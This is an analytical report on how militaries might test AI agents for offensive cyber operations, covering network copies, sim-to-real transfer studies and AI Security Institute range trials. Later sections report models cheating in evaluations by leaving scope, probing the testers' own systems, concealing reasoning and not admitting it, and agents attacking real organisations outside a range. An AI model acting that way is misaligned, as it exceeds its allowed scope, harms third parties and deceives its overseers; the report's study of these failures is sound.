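Small errors add up quickly. Suppose the operation against the logistics server depends on 40 components, counting machines, programs, accounts and settings. For illustration, assume that collectors record each one correctly with probability 0.98, and that each stays unchanged through any given month with probability 0.97. A network whose owner installs security updates every month might well change faster.

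On the day the collectors finish, the whole record is right with probability 0.98^40, or about 45%. Over the next two months, each of the 40 components has two chances to change, which makes 80 chances in all:

0.98^40 × 0.97^80 ≈ 0.446 × 0.087 ≈ 0.039

The record therefore has about a 4% chance of still being entirely right. On average, the entries for about three of the 40 components are wrong by then, mostly because the components have changed since the collectors looked.

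This calculation assumes that errors and changes are independent, but in real networks they tend to occur together. An administrator who updates one server often updates the others the same night, and a collector who misreads one machine may misread every machine of that type. If all the recording errors came together and so did all the changes, the record would be entirely right 92% of the time (0.98 × 0.97²) and entirely wrong otherwise. The figure for a real network is probably between 4% and 92%, and planners would need to know how that network changes to narrow the range.

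Not every mismatch matters. Newer software on a printer, for example, would probably make no difference to an attack on the logistics server. If only one mismatch in ten would affect the operation, the chance of having no harmful mismatch after two months is about 73%, compared with a 4% chance of having no mismatch at all. But the calculation covers only components that somebody recorded, so it leaves out parts that nobody observed and parts that the builders omitted.

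### Why a copy of an adversary's network is rarely a digital twin

A copy would go out of date much less if it were a true digital twin, continually corrected with data from the target. Under the definition in the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a digital twin must also make predictions and inform decisions, and information must flow both ways, with data from the real system updating the model and the model guiding changes to the real system or to the sensors watching it.

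The owner of a network can collect data from both the network and its twin, as a single monitoring system does for a small wireless network in *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (do Amaral and Sofia, 2026). The tutorial describes several ways to imitate the condition of a wireless link. For example, builders can replay a recording, which is valid only for the conditions it captured, or continuously adjust the twin from live measurements, which requires a running physical network. Although they had full access to the real network, do Amaral and Sofia left automatic updating for future work.

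To keep the copy current, an attacker would need to extract a steady stream of data from the target network for months without being noticed. A more complete stream gives defenders more to find, and a defender who finds it will probably rebuild or disconnect the machines involved. Planners are therefore likely to update the copy only when a collection effort succeeds, leaving it increasingly out of date between updates.

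The attack can also stop working before it is used. Aybar notes that most cyber weapons depend on a flaw in the target, which the adversary may fix during routine maintenance without the attacker knowing. Tests on the range would not reveal the fix because the copy would still have the flaw, and rehearsals might even go better as the team improved.

The National Academies say that a digital twin may need continual validation as the physical system changes. This is straightforward in principle for the system's owner, who can measure both, but an attacker without current access cannot compare the copy with the real network.

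### Checking emulations against real networks

Much of the public research on whether emulated networks behave like real ones comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Its researchers apply verification and validation to the emulation itself. *Verification of Cyber Emulation Experiments Through Virtual Machine and Host Metrics*, by Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues, uses measurements from the virtual machines and the computers that run them. Validation requires data from the real network.

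Crussell and colleagues compared virtual and physical equipment in more than 10,000 experiments in which one computer requested fixed web pages from another. The program's interactions with the operating system had a nearly identical structure on both, and in a talk on this comparison Crussell (2019) put the virtual results within 10% of the physical ones. Virtual and physical equipment differed more in how the network drivers, the software that operates the network cards, divided data into packets. With one driver, a few runs stalled, typically for 13 seconds, when the driver locked up. A tool designed to give up after ten seconds of silence would have quit in those runs, and testers might have blamed the tool.

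Two emulations of the same network can also produce different results. For *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds* (Tarman, Rollins and colleagues, 2021), teams at Sandia and Texas A&M University ran the same experiment on different emulation software. A program searched a power company's network for vulnerable devices while a detection system watched for the search. The teams used the same versions of both programs, but their results at first differed significantly. They eventually discovered that one team wasn't restarting the detection system between runs, so traffic left over from one run could affect the alerts in the next. Once both teams restarted it, the results matched much more closely.

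The teams also showed why a statistical test can't determine whether two results are close enough. In one scenario, their alert times differed by only milliseconds, but the times within each set varied so little that the test found a significant difference. In another, alert times varied by tens of seconds and the test found no significant difference. Testers therefore need to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter to the operation.

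The same groups later used real power-grid equipment. In *Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed* (Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues, 2023), they ran the search 1,000 times per scenario in both the emulation and the physical testbed, and compared how many devices it had found at each second. The results matched exactly when the search order was fixed and no packets were dropped. With a random order and a tenth of the packets dropped, the results differed slightly, but not enough for the statistical test to reject the hypothesis that they came from the same distribution.

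This is encouraging, but it validates less than it may seem to. Only four of the 24 devices on the "physical" side were real, and the experiment didn't use their control functions. The results were also bound to match near the end, because each network had only four vulnerable devices and the search had found them all by then. The experiment supports using emulation to study this kind of search, but it didn't test whether an emulated relay would respond like a real one to an attempt to disable it.

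The most useful finding may be that the real relays at first did not respond to the searching computer, because they accepted connections only from an approved machine. The team solved this by adding the computer to the approved list, which an attacker can't ask the owner to do. Huang and colleagues also report that experts needed substantial effort to configure and debug the physical experiment before it reproduced the emulated one, even though they controlled both.

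### The case for imperfect copies

Planners can reasonably answer much of this by noting that only the parts on the operation's path need to match. The National Academies also ask that a digital twin be "fit for purpose", not identical to its target. If five of the 40 components are on the path to the depot's server, there is a 67% chance that all five are still as recorded after two months, and collectors can raise that chance by concentrating on those five.

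Industrial targets should be easier still. Their operators buy standard controllers from a small number of manufacturers, keep them for years and avoid updates that would interrupt production. A state can buy the same model and test on it, much as Stuxnet's makers tested on real centrifuges. A state with persistent access to the network can also check it again shortly before the operation. If the last check was a week ago, the 67% becomes about 87%. The tool can also compare its surroundings with the record on arrival and do nothing if they don't match, so an outdated record leads to a failed operation instead of an accident.

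For a fixed-logic tool on a known route, this reply is mostly right about the intended effect. It is much weaker on collateral effects, because many of the systems at risk are off the route and so missing from the copy. It is also weaker for agents, because planners can't predict which five components will be on an agent's route.

Standard equipment is also of limited help in making a copy, because owners configure it differently. Dwyer and colleagues argue that knowing which controller a site uses is unlikely to be enough without knowing how the site has integrated it. The relays that did not respond were commercial products, but a list of approved machines on each one stopped the search.

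Persistent access is the strongest part of the reply. Dwyer and colleagues think attackers may need to be inside the network already to get detailed enough knowledge of it. But planners can see only the parts they have access to, and they can't count on having access everywhere. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to work in networks with no outside connection, where fresh data would be especially hard to get regularly.

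### Turning a network into a task

Even a perfect copy could mislead an agent that learns by practice. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's performance in training or testing and its performance on a real network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 25 specialists, divides this gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the copy and the real network, including its users and the agent's opponents. The modelling gap comes from how designers turn the network into a task: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how time passes and what earns a reward.

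Many training environments make the agent and its opponent take turns, while on a real network everyone acts at once. Some also supply what the workshop's participants called "magic" observations, such as a reliable signal that an intruder controls a machine, which no real monitoring tool could provide. An agent may come to depend on information it won't have on a real network. Copying the target's machines more accurately can't correct this, because the fault is in what the designers let the agent observe.

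The paper is about agents that defend networks, but an attacking agent would have the same problem. A training range might report immediately that the depot's server is down. In the real operation, the agent would have to infer this from the server's failure to respond, which could also mean that the connection had failed. An agent that always received the report in training would have no practice telling these two cases apart, and might attack a server that was already down or move on from one that was still running.

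Hicks and colleagues recommend checking whether a simplified training environment allows the same actions as emulated or real machines, and whether those actions lead to the same observations and results. They also warn against judging an agent by its average reward, which shows only how well it has learned to earn that reward. They want testers to measure what happened on the network.

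## Experiments that move trained agents from one network to another

Researchers can measure part of the sim-to-real gap by training an agent on one network and running it on another. Several groups have done this since 2023, some with attacking agents and others with defending agents. All their test networks were simulations or emulations, so "real" in these papers usually means virtual machines running real software.

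### How an agent learns

*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical setup in CyGIL, a training system from Canada's defence research agency. An attacking agent starts on one machine in a small, mostly Windows network and tries to take over the server that manages all user accounts.

The agent observes a set of numbers describing what it has discovered so far. It can choose among 16 actions, such as looking for other machines or trying to move to one, and an existing attack tool carries them out. Reaching the server earns 100 points. With each action, the agent loses one point for every machine that carries it out, or eight if the agent lacks information the action needs. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the server or after 80 steps, and the best possible score is 92.

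In the total reward that training tries to raise, later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 100 that comes after 20 further steps counts as about 82, so the agent gets a higher total by reaching it sooner. A detour through another machine lowers that total by only a few points.

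Besides the "magic" observations that Hicks and colleagues describe, an agent can come to depend on other quirks of its simulator. For example, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a simulator for defending agents, found that the simulator silently drops any action an agent chooses while still busy with an earlier one, and sometimes penalizes the agent for that action anyway.

### What a transfer test measures

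In a transfer test, researchers usually stop training the agent, run it on a second network and compare the two scores. The result depends heavily on how the second network differs from the first. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases in *The MAL Simulator*. Most studies test an agent on the same problem it trained on, which shows only that it learned something. A harder test uses new networks of the same general kind, such as ones from the same random generator. The hardest test uses a network that differs significantly from anything in training, as when an agent moves from simulation to reality.

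Attacking the logistics depot would be the hardest kind of test, even if the agent had trained on the best available copy of the depot's network.

### CyGIL's simulator

Training directly on CyGIL's emulated network took between 7 and 20 days, so Li and colleagues recorded what happened there and generated a simulation from the records. The simulation uses recorded frequencies as probabilities, so if an action in a given situation led to a certain result in 7 of 10 recorded tries, that result has a probability of 0.7. An action that was never tried in that situation generally changes nothing in the simulation.

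In a simulation built this way, agents learned the best route in 6 to 26 minutes on average, depending on the learning method. Li and colleagues then shortened the recording stage by switching between the emulation and the simulation. They put the resulting agent back on the emulated network, where it followed the best route in all 50 runs. This was the easiest kind of transfer test, because the agent returned to the network its training data came from, though Li and colleagues call the result "full transferability".

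The method also needs a lot of access to an emulated network. The records came from more than 100 attempts on that network, and the first 113 included over 8,000 steps. Ten days of random actions did not produce a good enough simulator. A state would have to collect such data on its own emulation of the depot, so CyGIL can make training much faster but adds no knowledge of the target.

### Generalising at the expense of target selection

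In a second paper from the same group, *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent could cope with changes to the network. They compared different designs for the agent's observation and found that the design affected which machines the agent could attack.

The first design gave the agent a table with a row for each of up to 100 machines and 25 columns of facts, plus a map of the machines' connections. It left out the machines' addresses, so new addresses made no difference. But the agent failed if it discovered the machines in a different order or found more of them than before, even in many cases where its old plan would still have worked.

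The second design left individual machines out of the observation. For each kind of information, the agent saw only whether it had any and whether its last action had found more. For example, it might know that it had a password, but not whose. The agent chose a type of action, and by default the attack tool tried it from every machine under its control against every machine where it might apply.

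This agent generalised well to changes that left in place everything its attack depended on. Li and colleagues changed the emulated network in four ways: they gave machines new addresses, changed their names and order of discovery, added and removed machines, and moved machines on the attack route to other parts of the network. The machines kept their weaknesses, and those on the route could still reach one another. The agent succeeded in all 10 runs on each version.

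The agent achieved this, in the paper's words, by "trading off the precise target selection capability". Li and colleagues accepted that because their agent was meant for finding weaknesses in friendly networks and training defenders. They also argue that picking one exact machine is fragile, because an attacker's information about machines is often wrong or out of date.

In a military operation the loss is much more serious, because the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. If the depot shares its network with a clinic, and the logistics server and the clinic's appointment server have the same flaw, the second design gives the agent no way to tell the two servers apart or to act on only one. A penalty for harming the clinic would at most teach the agent to avoid that type of action, so it would leave the logistics server alone too.

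Engineers could put the restriction in the attack tool rather than the agent. The tool still stores each machine's address, so it could block actions against any machine that isn't on an approved list. This safeguard is sensible where planners know the network well enough to write the list. But the main reason they want an agent that generalises is to use it on networks they don't know well.

Li and colleagues were still working on a third design, which shows the agent each available command and some facts about that command's target, so that the agent can choose a single machine. More facts made the choice more precise, but too many made the agent worse at handling new networks.

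Later designs have reduced this conflict but not removed it. In a Swedish experiment described below, the defending agents can choose one machine in a network of any size. They see each machine's type and its relations to other things, but not its name, so two machines that match in both look identical. For an attacking agent, a name or an owner might be the only sign that a machine belongs to a clinic.

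### Training on varied networks

In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) built a simulator and an emulator that accept the same commands, so an agent can move from one to the other unchanged. They first compared two agents in the simulator. One read the machines as a fixed list of up to 30, while the other applied the same learned rule to each machine, however many there were. The agents did about equally well on the kinds of network they had trained on, but the second did better on networks with a new size and layout.

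Janisch and colleagues then ran the second agent once in the emulator, on a network of 10 virtual machines that included the router and the attacker's computer. The agent found and opened a protected file in 17 steps. Some actions failed because connections were unreliable, and the agent recovered by trying again. It had no memory, and a failed action left its observation unchanged, so it usually chose the same action again. Retrying works when a fault is temporary, but the agent would probably also keep repeating an action that could never succeed. The test included no defender who could have noticed repeated attempts.

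The agent also broke into a machine that held nothing of interest. This was harmless in the experiment, but in an operation it could be a scope violation.

Varying the training network can make agents less brittle. In *Mind the Gap*, a study led from China's National University of Defense Technology, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) took virtual machines with 20 different software flaws and made three altered versions of each. They kept each flaw but changed details such as the operating system version and the other running services. Agents trained with two standard methods broke into 14% and 44% of the altered machines. An agent that also practised on five simulated variants written by a language model broke into 92%. Each test used a single machine, so the agents did not have to find a route through a network or choose a target.

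Changing only a network's addresses can make an agent fail. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a simulated network of 11 machines with five sets of addresses, then tested them on the same network with a sixth. Agents that relied on particular addresses did much worse on the new set, while the performance of one that worked from a more abstract description declined less. Agents built on language models did best.

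Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues report the smallest drop in performance. They made 30 simulated versions of one network by leaving out different machines, trained an attacking agent on 15 and ran it 10 times on each of the others. It scored −301 on the unseen versions and −288 on the familiar ones, while ordinary search methods scored −717 or worse. The score penalised unnecessary steps, so the agent had learned to avoid some of them. But its task was to reach the data on every machine, so there were no machines it was supposed to leave alone.

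These results support training on many versions of a target, similar to those Aybar proposed for exploring unknown settings. Testers would have to keep some versions out of training, because a version the agent has practised on is no longer a fair test.

### From one simulator to another

In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attacking agents between two simulators built by different organisations. Each simulator describes machines and actions in its own way, so they wrote a translation layer that expressed both in terms of the stages of an attack. They also trained a neural network, called an encoder, to make observations from the two simulators look alike.

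The agent trained in a simulator called CyberWheel and was tested in NetSecGame, the simulator that Ondřej and colleagues used, with 500 attempts for each of three random seeds. An agent choosing actions at random won 0.2% of attempts. The trained agent won 13.5% without translation, 47.4% with translation, and 45.2% with both translation and the encoder.

Saika and colleagues emphasise that the encoder cut the performance gap between the two simulators by 70%. The figure is correct but makes the encoder look more useful than it was, because the gap shrank only as the agent got worse in its home simulator. The agent won 99.1% of attempts there with translation alone and 60.5% with the encoder, while its result in the new simulator stayed about the same.

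The encoder was far more useful in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator that differs more from CyberWheel. The agent won all 20 of its attempts with the encoder and none with translation alone. However, the test network was a chain of machines, which gives an agent few chances to go the wrong way. The study leaves branching networks for later work.

Saika and colleagues report no success rate for an emulated network, only how often different agents used each type of action. The transferred agents' mix of actions was closer to that of an agent made for the emulator (a divergence of about 0.09, where zero means identical) than the original agent's mix was (0.11). This is weak evidence of whether the transferred agents would succeed, because two agents can use the same mix of actions in a different order or against different machines. Saika and colleagues leave full emulation tests for later,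 and expect problems from mismatched software versions and from results that arrive late or only indirectly.

### Defending agents on a Swedish range

The largest test on real software was of automated defenders. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues describe it in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026). They used a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network had 37 virtual machines, and in some episodes programs imitated office workers. An automated attacker worked for two hours at a time while a defender could shut machines down or cut them off from other parts of the network. The team ran 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender.

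Two of the defenders had learned in the MAL Simulator, one of them with 1% false and missed alerts added. A third followed a fixed rule and acted on every alert, and a fourth did nothing. Five people with experience of reading security logs also tried the task. The score added the cost of the attack to the cost of disrupting the network. The attacker had a "Guided" setting, in which it kept to the fastest route to one server, and an "Exploratory" setting, in which it wandered. With imitation workers present, the average costs were:

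| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Learned with false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned without false alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Humans | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the Guided attacker on the range, doing nothing beat every automated defender, because the defenders kept shutting down useful machines in response to false alerts. In the simulator, doing nothing had been the worst choice by a wide margin. The two tests differed in their attackers and length, so the simulator's errors can't explain the whole reversal, but some of them mattered. The better agent had trained with a false-alert rate of 1%, while the rate on the range was 3.3% when the imitation workers were active.

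The result also depends on how the scoring weighs an intrusion against switching off a machine. Nyberg and colleagues calculate that the penalty for attacks would have to be about 30% higher before any automated defender was worth using against the Guided attacker. They conclude that the agents are still far from practical, and suggest training them further on data from the range itself.

Among the mishaps the team listed, a fault stopped the attacker from working properly in some rounds, and the team credited the defenders with blocking it. They noticed the mistake only when the defender that did nothing scored just as well. After that, they began each day by running the attacker alone. Testers of an offensive tool need a similar check in reverse, a run without the tool, to make sure the server doesn't fail by itself.

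### Transfer to a network the builders have not seen

CyGIL's perfect scores and NASimEmu's successful run both come from emulations that the agent's own developers built. These results show that an agent can move between two models made by the same people, who may have made the same mistake in both. If the developers wrongly believe that a router forwards a certain kind of traffic, the agent can learn to depend on that traffic and still pass the test.

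The two autumn 2026 studies are more independent. Saika and colleagues used other groups' simulators, and Swedish defence agencies had designed and built the range network. But the Swedish defenders learned in a model made from an inventory of that network, an advantage an attacker wouldn't have.

Failures in these experiments are therefore more informative than successes. An agent that fails when a simulation's addresses change will probably fail on an adversary's network too. Success shows only that the agent can handle that one change, usually with no defender present and with the vulnerabilities it exploits still in place.

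A better experiment would use two teams. One would build a network and keep its design secret. The other would copy the network using only what it could learn through reconnaissance, train an agent on the copy, and then release the agent on the original. This would measure the copy's errors and the agent's response to them together, and existing ranges could host it. The testers should also count the machines outside the target that the agent touched, since no experiment described here scored an attacking agent for leaving those machines alone.

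## Range trials of language-model agents

Agents built on language models can attack a network they have never been trained on because their training gives them broad knowledge of computers. A tester can therefore put one on an unfamiliar range, give it a goal and see how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a long series of such trials. AISI wants to warn people about what attackers could do with these models. Its results are much better evidence of that than of whether a particular agent is fit for a particular operation, which an army would want to know.

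### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network. It has about 20 machines in four sections, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which has run a joint assessment with AISI. Experts built in a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

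A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. An attacker there also has to get through ordinary office systems.

AISI counts how many steps the agent completes, and usually gives each leading model ten attempts. Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The budget covers everything the model reads, as well as its reasoning and output (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The test software shows the model whether it has finished, but not how much progress it has made.

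Range trials of language-model agents are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length attempt costs roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's Claude models and $1.19 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A military tester could easily afford hundreds of runs, so cost does not justify making only ten.

### From three in ten to twelve in twelve

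The first complete solution of The Last Ones came in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The joint assessment with CAISI followed in July. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave results from Zero Energy, a much harder range.

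| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
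| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Three attempts reached the end, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. This shows impressive skill, but an operation that stops after 18 of 32 steps has failed, and it leaves traces for the adversary to find. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office systems, so the result is not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

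On a long chain, a small improvement in the success rate per step can greatly increase how often an agent finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish 3 attempts in 10 (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30) and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. Real steps vary in difficulty, and agents tend to get stuck at particular ones. For example, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Each version of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts, so luck may also explain part of the difference between them.

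Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately plant a route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. It also says that a setup error gave the model a head start, so the score is probably somewhat too high.

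Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller improvement than AISI found. The success rate on multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On separate challenges using real software and hardware, the rate rose from 14% to 63% on those labelled easy and from 17% to 39% on those labelled hard, while neither model solved any in the top difficulty category. AISI's jump from no solutions to a solution every time is partly due to its use of one range with one end goal. An army that tested an agent on only one copy of a network would have the same problem, because an agent with a perfect score there could still fail 40% of the time on slightly different networks.

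The latest result, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It compares Kimi, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, with Mythos, an Anthropic model from June. The two did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. States that cannot buy the best American models can therefore test, modify and use a model only about half a year behind them.

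### Defenders, defensive tools and alerts

The early ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents weren't penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI acknowledged all three omissions in April and planned ranges with software that watches each machine for suspicious activity, active monitoring, and people or programs that respond during the attack. The stronger controls in Zero Energy are a step toward this, but Thesis9 says no security team was watching, so even the twelve perfect runs don't show how agents would perform against an active defender.

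Scores from a range without active defenders overestimate how well an agent would do on a defended network, because the agent can keep trying after a failure for as long as its budget lasts. On a real network, an administrator who notices the agent at step 5 may disconnect the machine it needs for step 6, and five hours is long enough for someone to notice. How much this matters depends on the defender and the attacker. In the Swedish experiment, human defenders greatly limited the damage when the attacker wandered, but did no better than having no defenders when it took the fastest route. For a small firm with no one on duty at night, scores from an undefended range may be about right.

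The lack of defensive tools also inflates the scores, though less evenly. Such tools can block a program or isolate a machine without waiting for a person, but they recognise some kinds of activity much better than others. An agent whose usual method triggers a tool could go from 6 successes in 10 to none, while another agent's score might hardly change. Testers therefore can't correct the scores by taking a fixed percentage off each one.

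The missing penalty for alerts is harder to interpret. The agent had no reason to avoid triggering them, so some of its successful runs would have failed on a monitored network, and the results overstate how often the same behavior would succeed there. But the agent might have been more discreet if instructed to, so the results may also understate how well it could do when trying to stay hidden. Testers would have to run it again with the penalty in place to find out.

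Two other features of these ranges make the agent's job easier. The builders of The Last Ones included a solution, while an adversary's network may have none that the agent can find in time. The test software also notifies the agent when it has finished, much like the "magic" observations in some training environments.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders because agents may soon solve every range of passive, vulnerable machines. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had made, which is another reason to restore every machine between runs.

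For an army, though, the biggest problem may be the goal the range sets. The Last Ones gives its highest score for taking over the whole network. On such a range, an agent sent to disable one server at the depot would get full marks for taking over the depot's entire network, even though this would violate the scope of its mission.

### Each result covers one configuration

Mythos Preview's completion rate on The Last Ones rose from 3 in 10 in April to 6 in 10 in May. Anthropic had given AISI a later checkpoint (a saved version of a model) under the same name, and AISI remarked that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases". A test certificate that named only "Mythos Preview" would have covered both checkpoints despite their different completion rates.

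The token budget matters just as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete the attack. AISI also found that, on shorter tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14.

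If performance is still rising when the token budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the later version of Mythos Preview at a high score and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, at a low one.

A lower bound is useful to someone worried about criminals, who may spend more than the tester did. Commanders planning an operation need to know what the agent will do with its actual budget, which may be smaller than the tester's. The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE slides show software arriving on a laptop, and the agents have to work without an outside connection, whereas the models that solved Zero Energy normally run in data centres. A model small enough for a laptop would need its own tests, and AISI's results give no reason to expect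 that it would pass them.

AISI found that newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An army that replaces the model inside a tested tool therefore has to repeat the tests, even if the new model is better on average.

Test conditions change as well. AISI switches off the models' cyber safeguards, so its scores don't apply to the versions the public can use. It also gave agents open internet access until July, when some of them acted against real people and organisations during a range trial (AISI, *Incident Report*). AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says most testing could resume around the start of October with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. These changes are sensible, but they make scores from before and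 after the pause harder to compare, since an agent with less internet access has fewer ways to get help.

### Prohibited shortcuts

A pass may also mean less than it seems because the agent broke the rules to get it. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model examined had sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters by attacking a practice system, within a set scope and under set rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model took a shortcut to the goal by going outside the scope or doing something the rules prohibited.

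Cheating rates were somewhat higher for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. It thinks the rate depends a lot on how a company trains its models. The true rates may be higher, because AISI relied on an automated monitor that can miss cases.

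Some of the shortcuts involved looking for the answer elsewhere, and others involved acting on systems that were not the target. In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model tried to reach AISI's own test systems from outside. The attempt failed, and AISI says it did no damage.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of it in 40% of cases. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

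A shortcut can reasonably count as resourcefulness when the question is what a criminal could do with the model, since real attackers don't follow rules. But if it works only because the test has a flaw, such as an answer posted online, the pass shows very little about real networks.

An army's agent would be under orders about which systems to leave alone. If it disables the logistics server by going through a forbidden machine, the run is a failure even though the server is down, so testers should score the route separately from the result. They also need some tests where the permitted route is blocked and the agent should give up, because solvable tasks don't show whether it will stop.

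AISI's percentages come from particular tasks and instructions. Other rules might produce more or fewer violations, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent would exceed its scope in an operation. But an agent that breaks the rules in even one run in ten would be very hard to approve for use near a hospital's network.

### Trials on real code and networks

Testers can avoid the artificial features of a range by using real systems, though the public trials of this kind covered only part of an attack. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre in June 2026, describes weekly meetings at which British officials scanned the government's public code with AI models. In a month, teams from nine organisations made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The findings included critical weaknesses, which the teams fixed, and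 problems that staff already knew about and had contained by other means.

This test used real code, but no agent attacked a live network. People checked the models' findings, and the Centre says agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can check them. The Centre also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it, and that several leading models scanned code about equally well in a well-designed process. If this also holds for attacks, an army would learn little by testing a model apart from the software around it.

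AISI came closer to a live trial in a case study published in July. Its staff spent two weeks using models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform. They worked on a staging copy, which engineers use to test changes before applying them to the live system. The models found several real problems, including a five-step attack path that cost less than £150 to discover.

The best-known comparison of agents with human experts on a live network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten professionals, six existing agents and the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines, some 400 times as many as in The Last Ones. ARTEMIS found nine valid weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost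 $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

ARTEMIS did well largely because of its design, which lets one agent direct several others. Existing agents such as OpenAI's Codex did worse than most of the human participants. ARTEMIS still struggled with programs that have graphical interfaces, and only 82% of its reports were valid. A false report to a university's security staff wastes their time, but in an operation an agent might act on the same false belief and damage the wrong machine.

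The study shows that an agent can cope with the size and untidiness of a real network, which no 20-machine range can show. But its participants were looking for weaknesses with the owner's permission, and nobody asked them to disable anything, keep it disabled or leave neighbouring machines alone. The study also had no replica of the network, so it can't show how much an agent's score drops between a range and a real network. AISI could measure that drop on a small scale by running the same agents on its staging and live platforms, since it owns both.

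## Exercises in which AI agents acted on real systems

Range trials are supposed to be harmless because nothing on the range matters to anyone outside it. But in several exercises in 2026, AI agents reached the real internet and attacked people and companies unconnected to the test. Nobody planned these incidents as experiments, but investigators later replayed parts of them under controlled conditions. The results are the best public evidence of what language-model agents do when the boundary around a range fails.

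### Four incidents at Anthropic

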